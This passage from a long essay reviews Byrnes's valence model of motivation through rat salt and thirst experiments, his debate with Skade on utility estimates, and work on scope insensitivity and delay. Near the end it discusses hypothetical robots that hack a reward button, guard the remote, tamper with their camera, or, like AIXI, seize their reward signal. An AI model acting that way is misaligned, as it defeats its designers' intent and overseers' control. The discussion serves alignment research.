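| Candy with ordinary socks | 5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Lucky socks without candy | 5 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

As the person experiences candy and the socks separately more often, the weight on candy approaches 10 and the weight on the socks approaches 0. Something the person has never tried, such as a new drug, starts with only the weights of the concepts they use to think about it.

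Credit can also move from an outcome to the actions that lead to it. After many successful trips, the concept "walking to the cabinet" might have a weight of +4. The walk alone then scores 4 − 3 = +1, so the person sets off without thinking of candy, and would do so even if someone had emptied the cabinet. Byrnes noticed this with his phone, which he at first took out to check Twitter and later found himself reaching for without knowing why.

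This is how he explains why overtrained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. A rat with less training thinks about both pressing and the food, while an overtrained rat thinks only about pressing. On this view, the same thought generator produces both habits and plans, and the same value function scores them, but only plans include the action's consequence.

Most theories of the two-step task instead assume two systems that compete or cooperate. A single value function would fit the mixed signal that Daw and colleagues found in the ventral striatum, but so would two systems that both send signals there.

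### Keeping a chain of steps together

Picking a lock takes several steps, and Byrnes thinks people use hierarchical concepts rather than keeping every step in mind at once. A person with a lock-picking guide can think "I'm following the instructions", and this one concept stands for the whole series of steps.

The concept matters because it changes what the person expects. Suppose bending the wire is fiddly and has a weight of −1. By itself, the step scores −1 and the person gives up. If they think of it as part of following the instructions, their world model predicts that the cabinet will open, and "eating candy" might be 0.5 active. The step then scores 5 − 1 = +4. If following instructions has worked before, it may also have gained a positive weight of its own.

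The person needs a concept that covers the current step and a world model that connects this concept to the candy, but doesn't need to compute a value for the wire. The connection weakens as the candy becomes more remote. Below an activation of 0.1, it no longer outweighs the fiddly work, so plans with distant rewards need another source of motivation.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes a case in which animals stopped avoiding something that had always been unpleasant. If valence came only from learned weights, they should have kept avoiding it.

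Twelve rats had tubes that could deliver liquid straight into their mouths. From time to time, a metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the tube then delivered a solution about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite side, with a different sound, was followed by sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

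One night the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe salt shortage, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they showed the rats the levers again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and soon began sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one. When their salt levels had returned to normal, they were much less drawn to the salt lever.

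Twelve rats is a small group, but the change was large and appeared in nearly all of them. If a TD learner had stored a value of −8 for the salt lever before the injection, the value would still have been −8 the next day, because nothing had happened to correct it. *Reward Bases* (2024) makes this point about TD models in general. It also applies to the value function in Byrnes's account, which by itself would have kept the rats away.

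Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which the body's current state alters a cue's learned value at the moment the animal meets it. Leaving out later rewards, the version they use amounts to:

motivation now = learned value + log κ

When the animal is in the same state as when it learned about the cue, κ (kappa) is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value doesn't change. If the learned value is −2 and a salt shortage raises κ to 20, adding the natural logarithm of κ, which is about 3, gives +1. The effect of the state has to be added to the learned value, because multiplying −2 by 20 would give −40 and the rats would have fled.

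But the same addition would make the third lever attractive, because 0 + 3 = 3, and the rats kept ignoring it. The increase must therefore apply only to cues for salt, which means the rats had learned that the salt lever predicted salt, not just something bad. Robinson and Berridge accept this and attribute it to a sensory memory of saltiness.

### Two explanations of the change

Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, base their explanation on that memory. Pavlovian learning is learning that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound predicted food. Theorists had usually treated such learning as model-free. Dayan and Berridge argue that the salt lever made the rats expect the taste of salt, and that their current need gave that taste a new value. They call this model-based because the rats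 predict an outcome instead of looking up a stored value.

The rats' behavior is also hard to explain by ordinary planning. A planner can predict the taste of salt, but it usually gets the value of a taste from memory. These rats remembered the taste only as disgusting, so something else must have made it attractive.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Byrnes, 2024) uses the third step of Byrnes's account to explain what overrode the value function's negative guess. The lever led one of the small bodily predictors to signal that a salty taste was coming. An innate circuit then applied an evolved rule that sets the valence high when the body is short of salt and salt is on its way. Because a lack of salt can kill, an animal that had to learn this rule by trial and error might not survive.

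Both explanations say that the rats had learned to expect a taste and that their bodily state turned the expectation into motivation. Byrnes objects mainly to the word "model-based", because he reserves "model" for what the cortex learns during a lifetime, and the innate circuit neither learns nor predicts anything. The rats did learn to predict the salt, so they had at least a very simple world model, but they didn't need to learn that salt would be good for them.

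*Reward Bases* shows that even the learned part could come from TD learning. Its model learns a separate value for each kind of reward and adds these values, weighted by the animal's current needs. If the lever has a salt value of 1 and the weight on salt changes from −5 to +5, the lever's total value changes from −5 to +5 at once. This works much like the successor representation. But the rats had never been short of salt, so they could not have learned the new weight from experience, and this model too needs an innate component to supply it.

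Byrnes acknowledges that his own explanation may be wrong. The rats' ordinary feed was probably a little salty, and they may sometimes have been slightly short of salt. Their value function could then have learned that salt is good when the body needs it, and generalized this to a much stronger salty taste. He thinks this is less likely, but the experiment does not rule it out.

### Thirsty rats that did not know what they wanted

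In a similar experiment, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then tested the rats while the animals were thirsty but not hungry, with the lever and chain disconnected. The rats did not adjust to their thirst, and pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Other rats, which had drunk the sugar water while thirsty before training, pressed the lever much more. It seems the rats had to learn from experience that sugar water is especially good when they are thirsty.

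Byrnes attributes the contrast to timing. In the salt experiment, the liquid arrived as the lever withdrew. In the thirst experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the drink and open a flap. He suggests that bodily predictions fade within seconds when there is a delay or an intervening step, while the value function can respond to outcomes much further away. The thirsty rat's innate circuits would therefore receive no signal that a drink was coming, and the rat would have to rely on learned values.

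An accidental finding from the same research supports him. Rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often when they were full, but they seldom opened the flap to get the food. Rats trained while full pressed slowly when they were hungry, but opened the flap often. Only the last action before the food, opening the flap, changed with the rats' needs. The smell of food behind the flap might have explained this, but a more careful experiment in 1995 also found that experience mattered more for distant consequences than for almost immediate ones.

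Dickinson once had the same experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning the idea of watermelon still appealed to him, so he set off to find more. He first felt nauseous when he could see the stalls, and he gagged when he took a bite. Similarly, a person who has eaten too much might still go to the cabinet for candy and lose interest on opening it.

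In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. After a bad experience, even the distant idea of a food can nauseate a person, so some bodily predictions must reach further than he had supposed. Robinson and Berridge instead explain the contrast by arguing that a cue such as the salt lever can itself become attractive when the body's needs change, whereas a decision to press a lever for a drink depends on remembering how good the drink was. In the thirst and salt experiments, the type of learning and the timing both differed, so the results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

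### Dopamine and bodily need

*Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* (Robke, Arbab and colleagues, 2024) measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, while rats encountered a cue for food. Once the rats had eaten their fill, the cue immediately triggered less dopamine release, even though they had not experienced the cue together with the unwanted food. This is good evidence that the learned signal depends on the body's state, but weaker evidence for an innate override, because the rats had been full before and could have learned that food is worth less on a full stomach.

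It is less clear that this dopamine drives the desire for salt. In the salt experiment, Robinson and Berridge found signs of greatly increased activity in the accumbens and in the area that supplies it with dopamine. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) also reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to salt when the body is short of it. But when the experimenters blocked dopamine receptors in the accumbens, the animals' appetite for salt did not change. They measured appetite for salt itself, so dopamine might still affect how attractive a cue is. The result is compatible with Byrnes's account, because his override starts in the hypothalamus and brainstem, but it does not directly support that account.

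### Doubts about value in the brain

Byrnes assumes that the brain gives each thought a single score, and many neuroscientists who study choice assume something similar. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) describes the standard economic picture, in which a chooser combines the size of a reward with its probability, delay and the effort it takes, then compares options on one common scale.

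Brain recordings seem to fit this picture. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and neighbouring areas respond more to things people value more, including money, tastes, smells and attractive faces. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), a review that questions the idea of a common scale of value, cites a finding that activity in part of this region tracks the rate at which people will trade money for a look at attractive faces. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reports that neurons there in animals respond to a smell that predicts juice, but less so once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice.

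It is harder to show that choices depend on these signals. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choices, but that damaging or silencing it has had conflicting effects. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that silencing the inner part of the region did not change economic choices. Several other regions carry value signals and might compensate, so a negative result in one region does not show that the brain can choose without value signals.

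Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv went further in 2021, arguing that the brain may not compute economic value by default. Brain activity that rises with value may reflect something else that rises with value, such as attention or readiness to act. People can often choose by a rule of thumb, and they can learn a policy directly from reward without storing what anything is worth, as the policy-only agent in the corridor does.

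A policy learner's preferences still track reward, so it is easy to mistake for an agent that stores values. The two differ when familiar options appear in new pairs. Suppose an agent learns about lever A, which gives a reward 50% of the time, alongside a lever that does so 20% of the time. It separately learns about lever B, which gives a reward 60% of the time, alongside one that does so 80% of the time. When first offered A and B together, an agent with accurate stored values picks B. A policy learner picks A, because it has learned to choose A and avoid B. The test is imperfect, because an agent whose value function scores each option relative to its alternatives would also pick A.

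These doubts count more against economic value than against valence. Byrnes does not claim that candy has a fixed worth on a common scale with money and faces, and he expects some preferences to be circular. He also places the learned guess in the striatum, so results from the orbitofrontal cortex bear on it only indirectly. But if people learn which actions to take without scoring them, the candy example's central explanation is wrong. The person would get up because getting up had been rewarded in similar situations, and the expected candy would matter only as a cue.

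### Choosing a goal first

*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues, 2014) argues that the brain evaluates plans differently before and after it commits to a goal. While people are choosing a goal, they weigh costs and benefits carefully. Once they have one, progress towards it brings small releases of dopamine and dominates how they value their actions. That is why someone can agonise over which task to start and then lose hours to solitaire. People pursuing a goal also work backwards from it to the actions that would achieve it, which takes less computation than predicting where every possible action might lead.

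The two accounts seem to differ when the person reaches the cabinet and finds the lock stiff. If the activation of "eating candy" drops from 0.9 to 0.2, a score based only on candy and tiredness drops to −1 and the person sits down again. On O'Reilly and colleagues' account, the person keeps trying because they have adopted the goal, and gives up only after a persistent lack of progress.

People often do persist in this way, but Byrnes could explain it by adding a concept. If "I'm nearly there" has a weight of +2, the total is 2 + 2 − 3 = +1 and the person carries on. O'Reilly and colleagues argue partly from everyday observations like this, and they also built a computer model to show that their mechanism could work. A better test would offer people the same remaining effort and chance of success either before or after they had committed to a goal. If commitment changed their choice even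 when they expected the same outcome, a single score would not be enough to explain it.

### How well other evidence supports the account

| Part of Byrnes's account | Evidence from other research | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Animals consider plans one after another | At a fork, cells in a rat's hippocampus fire as though it were running down each path | Whether a score decides which plan survives |
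| A learned critic predicts reward | Dopamine neurons respond much like a TD error, and Robke and colleagues found that the response to a cue depends on hunger | Whether one critic scores every kind of thought |
| Innate circuits can override learned values | Robinson and Berridge's rats approached a cue that they had always avoided | Whether the rats had already learned something about salt |
| A single score settles the choice | Several brain areas carry signals that track value | Whether choices depend on those signals |
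| The score is a weighted sum of concepts | No direct evidence | Whether the brain combines concepts in this way |

Byrnes says the thirsty rats learned that sugar water is good if they are thirsty. A plain weighted sum cannot represent that condition. Thirst would add the same amount to the thought of sugar water as to the thought of food pellets, so it could not change which one the rat preferred. The value function needs a combined concept, such as "drinking while thirsty", with its own weight.

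Byrnes says the value function is only roughly linear, and the thought generator could supply such a concept. But if it can supply a new concept whenever the weighted sum fails to predict a choice, the theory can fit almost any pattern of choices. To test it, researchers would have to identify the concepts in advance, estimate their weights from some choices and use those weights to predict others.

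## Working towards a distant goal with and without utility estimates

The thought of candy can keep a person motivated while they pick a lock because they expect to eat the candy within minutes. Someone studying for a degree or trying to cure a disease may wait years for the reward, so Byrnes's account needs another source of motivation to explain why they keep working.

In the spring of 2025, Byrnes discussed the problem with Simon Skade, who writes about AI alignment and posts as Towards_Keeperhood. The exchange began in the comments on *steve2152's Shortform*. Skade thinks an agent able to achieve very hard, distant goals would have to choose its plans by explicit utility estimates, meaning stated or computed guesses at how much each plan would achieve, weighted by probability. Byrnes thinks ordinary valence is enough.

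### The case for explicit estimates

Skade first argues that a long project can have many subgoals, and nobody keeps the whole chain in mind. For example, he said he did his own research mainly for the sake of a future in which happy people fill the galaxies, but he didn't usually picture that future while working.

He suggested that an agent could store a utility estimate with each subgoal. Suppose the final goal is worth 1,000, and a successful research project would raise the chance of reaching it by 2 percentage points. The project's success is then worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. If tonight's experiment raises the project's chance of success by 50 percentage points, the experiment is worth 10. The agent can remember the 10 and stop thinking about the rest of the chain. The value function would only have to turn that number into enough valence to keep the agent working.

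His second argument is that saving a thousand lives does not feel a thousand times as good as saving one, so an agent that goes by feeling will misjudge plans that differ greatly in scale. The agent can use its world model to do the multiplication correctly.

Skade also described how an agent might come to rely on such estimates. The agent finds that it makes better plans after asking what its goal is, so asking that question gains positive valence. Checking carefully whether a plan would achieve the goal gains valence in the same way. If these checks are consistently more accurate than the value function's guesses, the value function learns to copy them. The agent is then choosing based on the world model's estimates, and the value function adds little.

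Byrnes objected that the value function learns by something like TD learning, a simple rule with no foresight, so it would not start trusting utility estimates just because they will be useful later. This is a good objection if the agent's first reward comes after ten years, but a weaker one if the agent has already finished many week-long projects. TD learning could attach value to the concept "this option has the higher estimate" during those short projects, and the agent could then apply it to longer ones.

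In an earlier discussion, Skade argued that to do what people cannot yet do, such as solve quantum gravity, an AI system must search for ways to reach the goal and can't rely only on patterns learned from human writing. But this is an argument for planning in general. The thought generator in Byrnes's account also searches for plans, and it doesn't have to assign a number to each one.

### What Byrnes thinks keeps people going

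Byrnes accepts that people do small things for their consequences, such as climbing the stairs to fetch a sweater, but he thinks they rarely work for years on that basis. In his view, people stay with long projects mainly because each step already feels good, often because others would approve of it.

His example is someone saving for a car. They would be proud to tell their friends that they are saving, so saving feels good long before they own the car. They do not need to think about their friends each time, because once saving has gained positive valence, it is motivating by itself.

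The numbers below are illustrative. They use the weighted sum from the candy example for a tired student whose degree is four years away.

| Concept in the thought | Weight | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the degree | +10 | 0.05 | +0.5 |
| Studying while tired | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Being someone who works hard | +3 | 1 | +3 |

The first two rows add up to −1.5, so the student would stop if those were the only ones. The third row raises the total to +1.5, so they carry on.

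Byrnes develops the idea in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, where he calls the innate drive Approval Reward. People enjoy approval for its own sake, as they enjoy play and satisfying their curiosity, whereas a perfectly rational selfish agent would seek it only when it served some other end. On this view, the drive saves people some of the calculation that Skade thinks a capable agent must do.

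Byrnes also thinks that imagining approval can bring primary reward, even when nobody is watching. If someone secretly offered mathematicians a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and let them take all the credit, some would accept. Others would refuse, even though the world would admire them as much as if they had found the proof themselves. Byrnes says they would refuse because social rewards depend on what a person is thinking, and they would know they had not earned the praise.

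Skade found it odd that a thought alone would bring reward. A simpler design would give reward only when the agent actually impressed someone, and the value function would learn to predict that reward. He still thought Byrnes's version better explained how people can take on the values of fictional characters, who will never praise them.

Byrnes offers earning to give (taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary) as evidence that plans without social support are rare. He says most people who hear of it suspect a lie or something worse. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't help decide between the two accounts, because people who earn to give often have friends who admire them for it.

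### Why work at all, and why on this

Skade at first treated the value function as judging whether a plan would work, but he conceded that the thought generator does this when it predicts the outcome. He also accepted that people, himself included, probably get the motivation for long projects from something like social approval rather than from a value function that copies utility estimates.

He maintained that this explains only why someone works, not why they choose one problem over another. Approval might motivate Skade to do alignment research in general, but to choose a project, he would use his world model to judge which one was likely to reduce the risk of catastrophe more. He argued that people reach a distant goal through years of such choices.

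His extreme case is a "keeper", a person in the fictional world of dath ilan who has trained for years to estimate the expected utility of each action, and even of each thought. Skade thought it misleading to describe a keeper as an ordinary model-based learner with a critic. Byrnes saw no problem with that description, because if the keeper uses a method, using it must have positive valence, which comes from past reward.

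In Byrnes's account, the world model predicts what is likely to happen, and the value function evaluates how desirable it is. A prediction that plan A reduces the risk more than plan B motivates a person only if lower risk has positive valence. Byrnes allows that the concept "this has high expected utility" can itself acquire high valence, in which case a person will tend to do whatever they believe has high utility.

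So far the two positions are compatible. A driver's wish to get home explains why they are driving, and the satnav explains why they are on this particular road. Byrnes mainly explains the first and Skade the second. They still disagree about how much very capable agents would depend on explicit estimates. Byrnes points out that people have done very impressive things without anyone defining a utility function for them. Skade replies that picking a lock takes only a few steps, and that harder problems may require more consistency than a simple value function can provide.

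### One life or a thousand

A numerical example illustrates the disagreement about scale. Suppose saving one life has a valence of 5 and saving a thousand has a valence of 9. A rescuer can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving a thousand. If the activation of each outcome equals its probability, the certain rescue scores 5 and the gamble scores 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. The rescuer therefore saves one person, even though the gamble would save 500 people in expectation.

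The next table varies the chance of saving a thousand people.

| Chance of saving 1,000 | Valence | Expected lives | Choice by valence | Choice by expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.4 | 600 | The thousand | The thousand |
| 50% | 4.5 | 500 | The one | The thousand |
| 10% | 0.9 | 100 | The one | The thousand |
| 0.05% | 0.0045 | 0.5 | The one | The one |

The two methods disagree whenever the chance lies between 0.1% and about 56%. A rescuer who chose by valence alone would often save far fewer people than they could.

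A real rescuer might notice this, and Byrnes's account can include the thought "this option saves more people on average" with its own weight. If that weight is +2, the 50% chance scores 6.5 and beats the certain rescue, but a 10% chance scores only 2.9, so the rescuer still saves one person. If the weight is +5, the option with the higher estimate scores higher in every row, and the rescuer chooses as Skade would expect, but only because following the estimate has gained a high valence.

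The rescuer's effort might still not follow the estimate. If saving a million people had a valence of 10, the extra 5 would bring the certain prospect of it to 15, compared with 14 for saving a thousand. The rescuer would choose to save the million, but would hardly work a thousand times as hard to do it. Under Skade's first proposal, valence rises in proportion to the estimate, so the rescuer would work that much harder if they could, and a large enough estimate would outweigh hunger, pain and the need for sleep.

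### How people respond to large numbers

People's feelings seem to grow more slowly than the numbers they respond to. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year, and their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, respectively. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity. The payments were hypothetical, and some people may have just named a sum that felt right for a good cause.

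Real donations show a related pattern. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic described experiments in which people who had just earned five dollars could give some of it to a charity. They gave an average of $2.38 after reading about one hungry girl in Mali and $1.14 after reading statistics about millions of hungry people.

In another of these experiments, some people did simple calculations before deciding how much to give. They gave less to the girl than people who had first answered questions about their feelings, but calculating did not make anyone more generous towards the millions. This supports Byrnes on one point, since it suggests that calculation can weaken a feeling without supplying a new motive. It is weak evidence about people who have spent years learning to act on estimates.

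People handle scale better when they can compare options directly. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov found that people who saw only one appeal gave more for a single sick child than for a group of eight. When people saw both appeals and had to choose, they no longer favored the single child. Many people would probably choose an even chance of saving a thousand lives over saving one. If so, valence for each outcome on its own would be a poor guide to their choice, and they would need something like the comparison concept above.

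The evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because both men expect the value function to be insensitive to scale. It supports Skade's premise that feelings are a poor measure of large stakes. It gives less support to his conclusion that capable agents will overcome the problem with explicit estimates, since people can make such estimates and often fail to act on them.

### How people respond to long delays

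Psychologists measure impatience by offering people a smaller reward now or a larger one later. The answers usually fit a curve better than the fixed discount per step that most AI systems use:

V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the amount, D is the delay in days, V is what the delayed amount is worth now, and k measures impatience. In 1999 Kris Kirby and colleagues compared heroin users with people who did not use drugs, whose average k was about 0.013. At that rate a reward loses half its value in 77 days and 83% in a year. After ten years it would be worth about 2% of its full value. That last figure extrapolates far beyond the experiment's delays, which were at most six months, and people are usually more patient about larger sums.

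The curve also predicts that people will change their minds. With k = 0.013, $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now, so a person prefers $50 today. If both rewards are a year further away, the $50 is worth $8.70 and the $100 is worth $14.19, so the same person prefers the $100. Once the year has passed, they take the $50. Similarly, someone can sincerely plan to start a thesis next January and find in January that they would rather not. With a fixed discount per step, the order of the two rewards would never change.

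So a distant reward is a weak motive, yet people do finish degrees. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach (2017) asked people about their New Year's resolutions. Most had made their resolution for a delayed benefit, but the importance of that benefit did not predict who would keep going, whereas those who enjoyed the activity were more likely to. This fits Byrnes's claim that each step has to feel good. But people reported enjoyment, which may have had nothing to do with approval, and succeeding may have made the activity more enjoyable.

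Approval can also come too early. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues reported in 2009 that students worked less towards a career goal after someone had acknowledged their intention to pursue it. If people get approval for announcing a plan, they may have less left to earn by carrying it out, so approval has to depend on the work to sustain a project.

Making a goal more vivid also helps. In 2010, Jan Peters and Christian Büchel found that people were more willing to wait for a delayed payment when reminded of an event, such as a holiday, that they had planned for around the time the money would arrive. Byrnes's account predicts this if the reminder makes the future more active in a person's thoughts. Nobody in the experiment had to work for years, so it does not show that vivid thoughts would be enough to sustain such work.

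### Goals that lose their link to reward

Byrnes does not think that calling something "utility" makes it motivating. He imagines declaring that his utility is the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons. He could estimate how any plan would affect that share, but since it has no connection with his primary rewards, raising it would seem pointless and he would not bother.

Skade suggested a way around this. If a keeper's training had rewarded productive thinking, then thinking productively would have high valence whatever it was about, and the keeper could pursue almost any goal. Byrnes replied that this assumes learning ends with training, whereas in people, reward keeps correcting the value function. For example, someone who has always loved jazz may put some on while depressed and get no pleasure from it. They turn it off and learn not to expect pleasure from it in that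 mood.

The update rule shows how quickly a goal could fade. Suppose a project has a weight of +6, the effort of each session has a weight of -2, the learning rate is 0.1, and the sessions bring no reward. If the weight of the effort stays fixed and we ignore later rewards, the project's weight shrinks by a tenth each session. After 11 sessions it falls below 2 and no longer outweighs the effort, so the person stops. If each session brings a reward of 3 from real or imagined approval, the project's weight moves towards 3 and the person can carry on indefinitely.

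Skade agreed that his suggestion was unrealistic for this reason. Byrnes acknowledged that approval can support many different goals. If a teacher the keeper admired had said a goal was good, the keeper might keep valuing it long after the course, because they could still imagine the teacher's approval.

That leaves more room for drift than the jazz example suggests. The listener finds out within a minute that the music is no longer enjoyable, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe decades away may never learn whether their work helped. Their friends' approval corrects them if they stop looking like someone who is preventing a catastrophe, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate that their friends share. In such cases the world model strongly influences what the person does, which is close to what Skade maintained.

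Subgoals can also gain value of their own. Byrnes gave the example of an inventor who wants a better microscope and realises that it needs a smaller laser. Suppose the thought of the laser starts with a value of 0 and leads to the thought of the microscope, which has a value of 6. With a discount of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5, one TD update raises the value of the laser thought to 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = 2.7. This value helps the inventor start work without a stored utility estimate. But if someone else finds a way to build the microscope without a laser, the inventor may still want to make the laser until experience lowers its value. An agent that recalculated its estimates would stop pursuing the laser at once.

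In a separate comment in *steve2152's Shortform*, Skade argued that designers should ask how a value function generalises from the rewards it has received, and not only whether it agrees with them. Past rewards don't determine how it will generalise to the inventor's laser or the catastrophe decades away.

### How to test the two accounts

The table compares an agent that follows the valence of each thought with one that has come to follow explicit utility estimates. Byrnes thinks people are mostly like the first. Skade's claim about the second is mainly a prediction about agents more capable than almost anyone alive.

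| Situation | Agent that goes by valence | Agent that follows explicit estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approves of the project | Stops, unless the work is rewarding in some other way | Continues while the estimate is high and following estimates still has positive valence |
| The project would help 1,000 times as many people | Cares a little more | Strongly prefers it to smaller projects |
| The goal no longer has any link to reward | Loses interest as its values adjust | Continues for longer, until reward weakens its trust in the estimates |

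Single cases are weak evidence for or against Byrnes's account. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for about seven years, mostly in secret, so the approval of other mathematicians cannot have rewarded him day by day. But the problem had fascinated him since childhood, and he could imagine how they would react to a proof. If curiosity and imagined approval both count as rewards, Byrnes's account is consistent with almost any persistence, unless someone measures each separately.

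People who care little about approval would make a better test. Byrnes believes that sociopaths have very weak approval and sympathy rewards, although some may have a strong drive for dominance. His account predicts that sociopaths will rarely stay with long projects that offer neither excitement nor power. A lack of realistic long-term goals is an item on Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which clinicians use to assess psychopathy, a closely related condition. This is weak support because the item helps determine who counts as a psychopath, and the checklist also includes impulsivity, which could disrupt long plans by itself.

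An experiment could separate the effects of approval and scale. Volunteers would choose one of several charity projects and be asked to work on it for an hour each evening for three months. The experimenters would vary how many people each project helped and whether other volunteers could see who had done the work. They would record each volunteer's choice and the number of evenings completed. If Byrnes is right about people, scale might affect the choice, but the number of evenings should depend mainly on approval and enjoyment. If the number of evenings rose steeply with the number of people helped, even among volunteers who worked anonymously and got little pleasure from imagining praise, that would be strong evidence against his account.

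Skade's claim about more capable agents needs a test on an artificial agent with a world model, a critic and stated estimates of what its plans would achieve. Researchers could change one estimate from 500 lives to 5 and leave the rest of the predicted outcome unchanged, much as Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban player's plans. If the agent switched plans, the estimate was guiding its choice. The researchers could then stop rewarding plans with high estimates while the agent kept learning. Byrnes would expect the agent to stop following the estimates before long. If it still followed them after a long period of this training, reward would influence its goals much less than he supposes.

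## Whether a capable agent pursues reward, and how it would behave

Most adults know that heroin is intensely pleasurable, yet few who have never taken it crave it. Skade uses this example to distinguish predicting a reward from wanting it. The world model of someone who has never taken heroin can predict that it would bring a large primary reward. But their value function learns from rewards they have received, and they have received none from heroin.

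One dose can change how a plan scores under the weighted sum from the candy example. Suppose "taking heroin" has a weight of 0 and "risking my life" has a weight of −6. The plan scores −6, so the person thinks of something else. If they take the drug anyway and it brings a reward of 50, the error is 50 − (−6) = 56. With a learning rate of 0.2, and only the weight on "taking heroin" being updated, that weight rises to 11.2. The plan now scores +5.2, although the person considers it as dangerous as before.

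People who take heroin for the first time usually do so for something they already value, such as pain relief or the approval of friends. The rats that suddenly wanted salt aren't a counterexample if Byrnes is right that they have an innate circuit for salt, since there was no selection pressure for one for heroin.

An agent that chose its plans by predicted reward would seek out heroin as soon as it read about the drug. Whether a capable agent pursues reward therefore depends on how it scores its plans, if it plans at all.

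### Four agents and a button

Philosophers face the same problem when they ask what reward corresponds to in people. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands on reward. It has to be simple enough to be an innate training signal, but it should also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. One quantity may not be able to meet both demands.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it puts in a bin. Its owner leaves a remote control on the table, with a button that sends the robot a reward of 100 each time it is pressed. The robot has never pressed the button.

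If the robot simply follows a policy shaped by past reward, it keeps collecting cans, because past rewards have strengthened actions such as picking up a can but not reaching for the remote. But if it presses the button by accident, the reward of 100 strengthens whatever it has just done. After a few more accidents, it may do little except press the button.

If the robot plans by scoring each possible future on the reward it expects to receive, it presses the button at once. It also has a reason to stop anyone from taking the remote away.

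A planner can instead use its current reward function to score the futures it predicts. If the function counts cans in the bin, a future spent pressing the button scores badly because few cans end up there. A robot that plans this way leaves the remote alone and would refuse an offer to rewrite its reward function. But a poorly chosen function can still produce bad behavior. If the function counts cans in the camera image, the robot can score well by taping a photograph of a full bin over the lens.

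A human-like agent evaluates possible futures with a learned value function, so its choice depends on what it has learned to value. A robot that values a clean floor can predict that pressing its reward button would make it care about the button and neglect the floor, so it would avoid the button, much as many people avoid heroin. A robot that has come to value reward itself would press the button.

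| How the robot chooses | A button it has never pressed | After one accidental press | A chance to rewrite its reward function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy shaped by past reward | Ignores it | Becomes more likely to press | Does not weigh the offer |
| Plans for the reward it will receive | Presses it and guards it | Keeps pressing | Sets the reward as high as possible |
| Plans with the current reward function | Ignores it, if the function counts only cans | Still ignores it | Refuses |
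| Plans with learned values | Ignores it, unless it already values reward | Starts to want it | Protects whatever it values now |

### Reward as a training signal

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that trained agents do not, in general, try to get reward. Under his strict test, an agent counts as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. The robot with the remote would have to choose 100 points and a dirty floor over a clean floor and no points.

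His argument starts from the claim that a reward can strengthen only what the agent was already thinking or doing, or something close to it. When someone goes out for pizza with friends and gets a reward from taking a bite, learning strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". If the person had been thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", learning would strengthen that thought too, and after many such meals they might come to care about reward for its own sake. But the reward does not create that thought.

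Turner argues that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, yet people do not make that their main goal. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the robot earned reward only by putting cans in a bin, training favoured wanting cans in the bin as strongly as wanting reward.

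Turner argues that textbook proofs that an agent will learn to maximize reward assume more exploration than any real agent does. Q-learning, for example, finds the policy with the highest return in small problems, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Under that condition, an agent for which cocaine was highly rewarding would end up crossing the world to get some. Turner says a real agent that tried everything would soon kill itself. In the corridor, an agent that has never opened the side door has no experience of the reward behind it.

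Experiments on animals fit this view. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats and let them stimulate themselves by pressing a lever. Some pressed it hundreds of times an hour. They did so after experiencing the stimulation, as the account of the untried drug predicts. But these experiments also show how strongly an animal can pursue direct reward once it has found it.

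### Where the claim breaks down

Turner limits his claim to model-free methods that adjust a policy directly. He accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable world to maximise its reward, would seize control of the reward signal. For the same reason, his claim does not cover any agent that plans by accurately predicting its own future reward.

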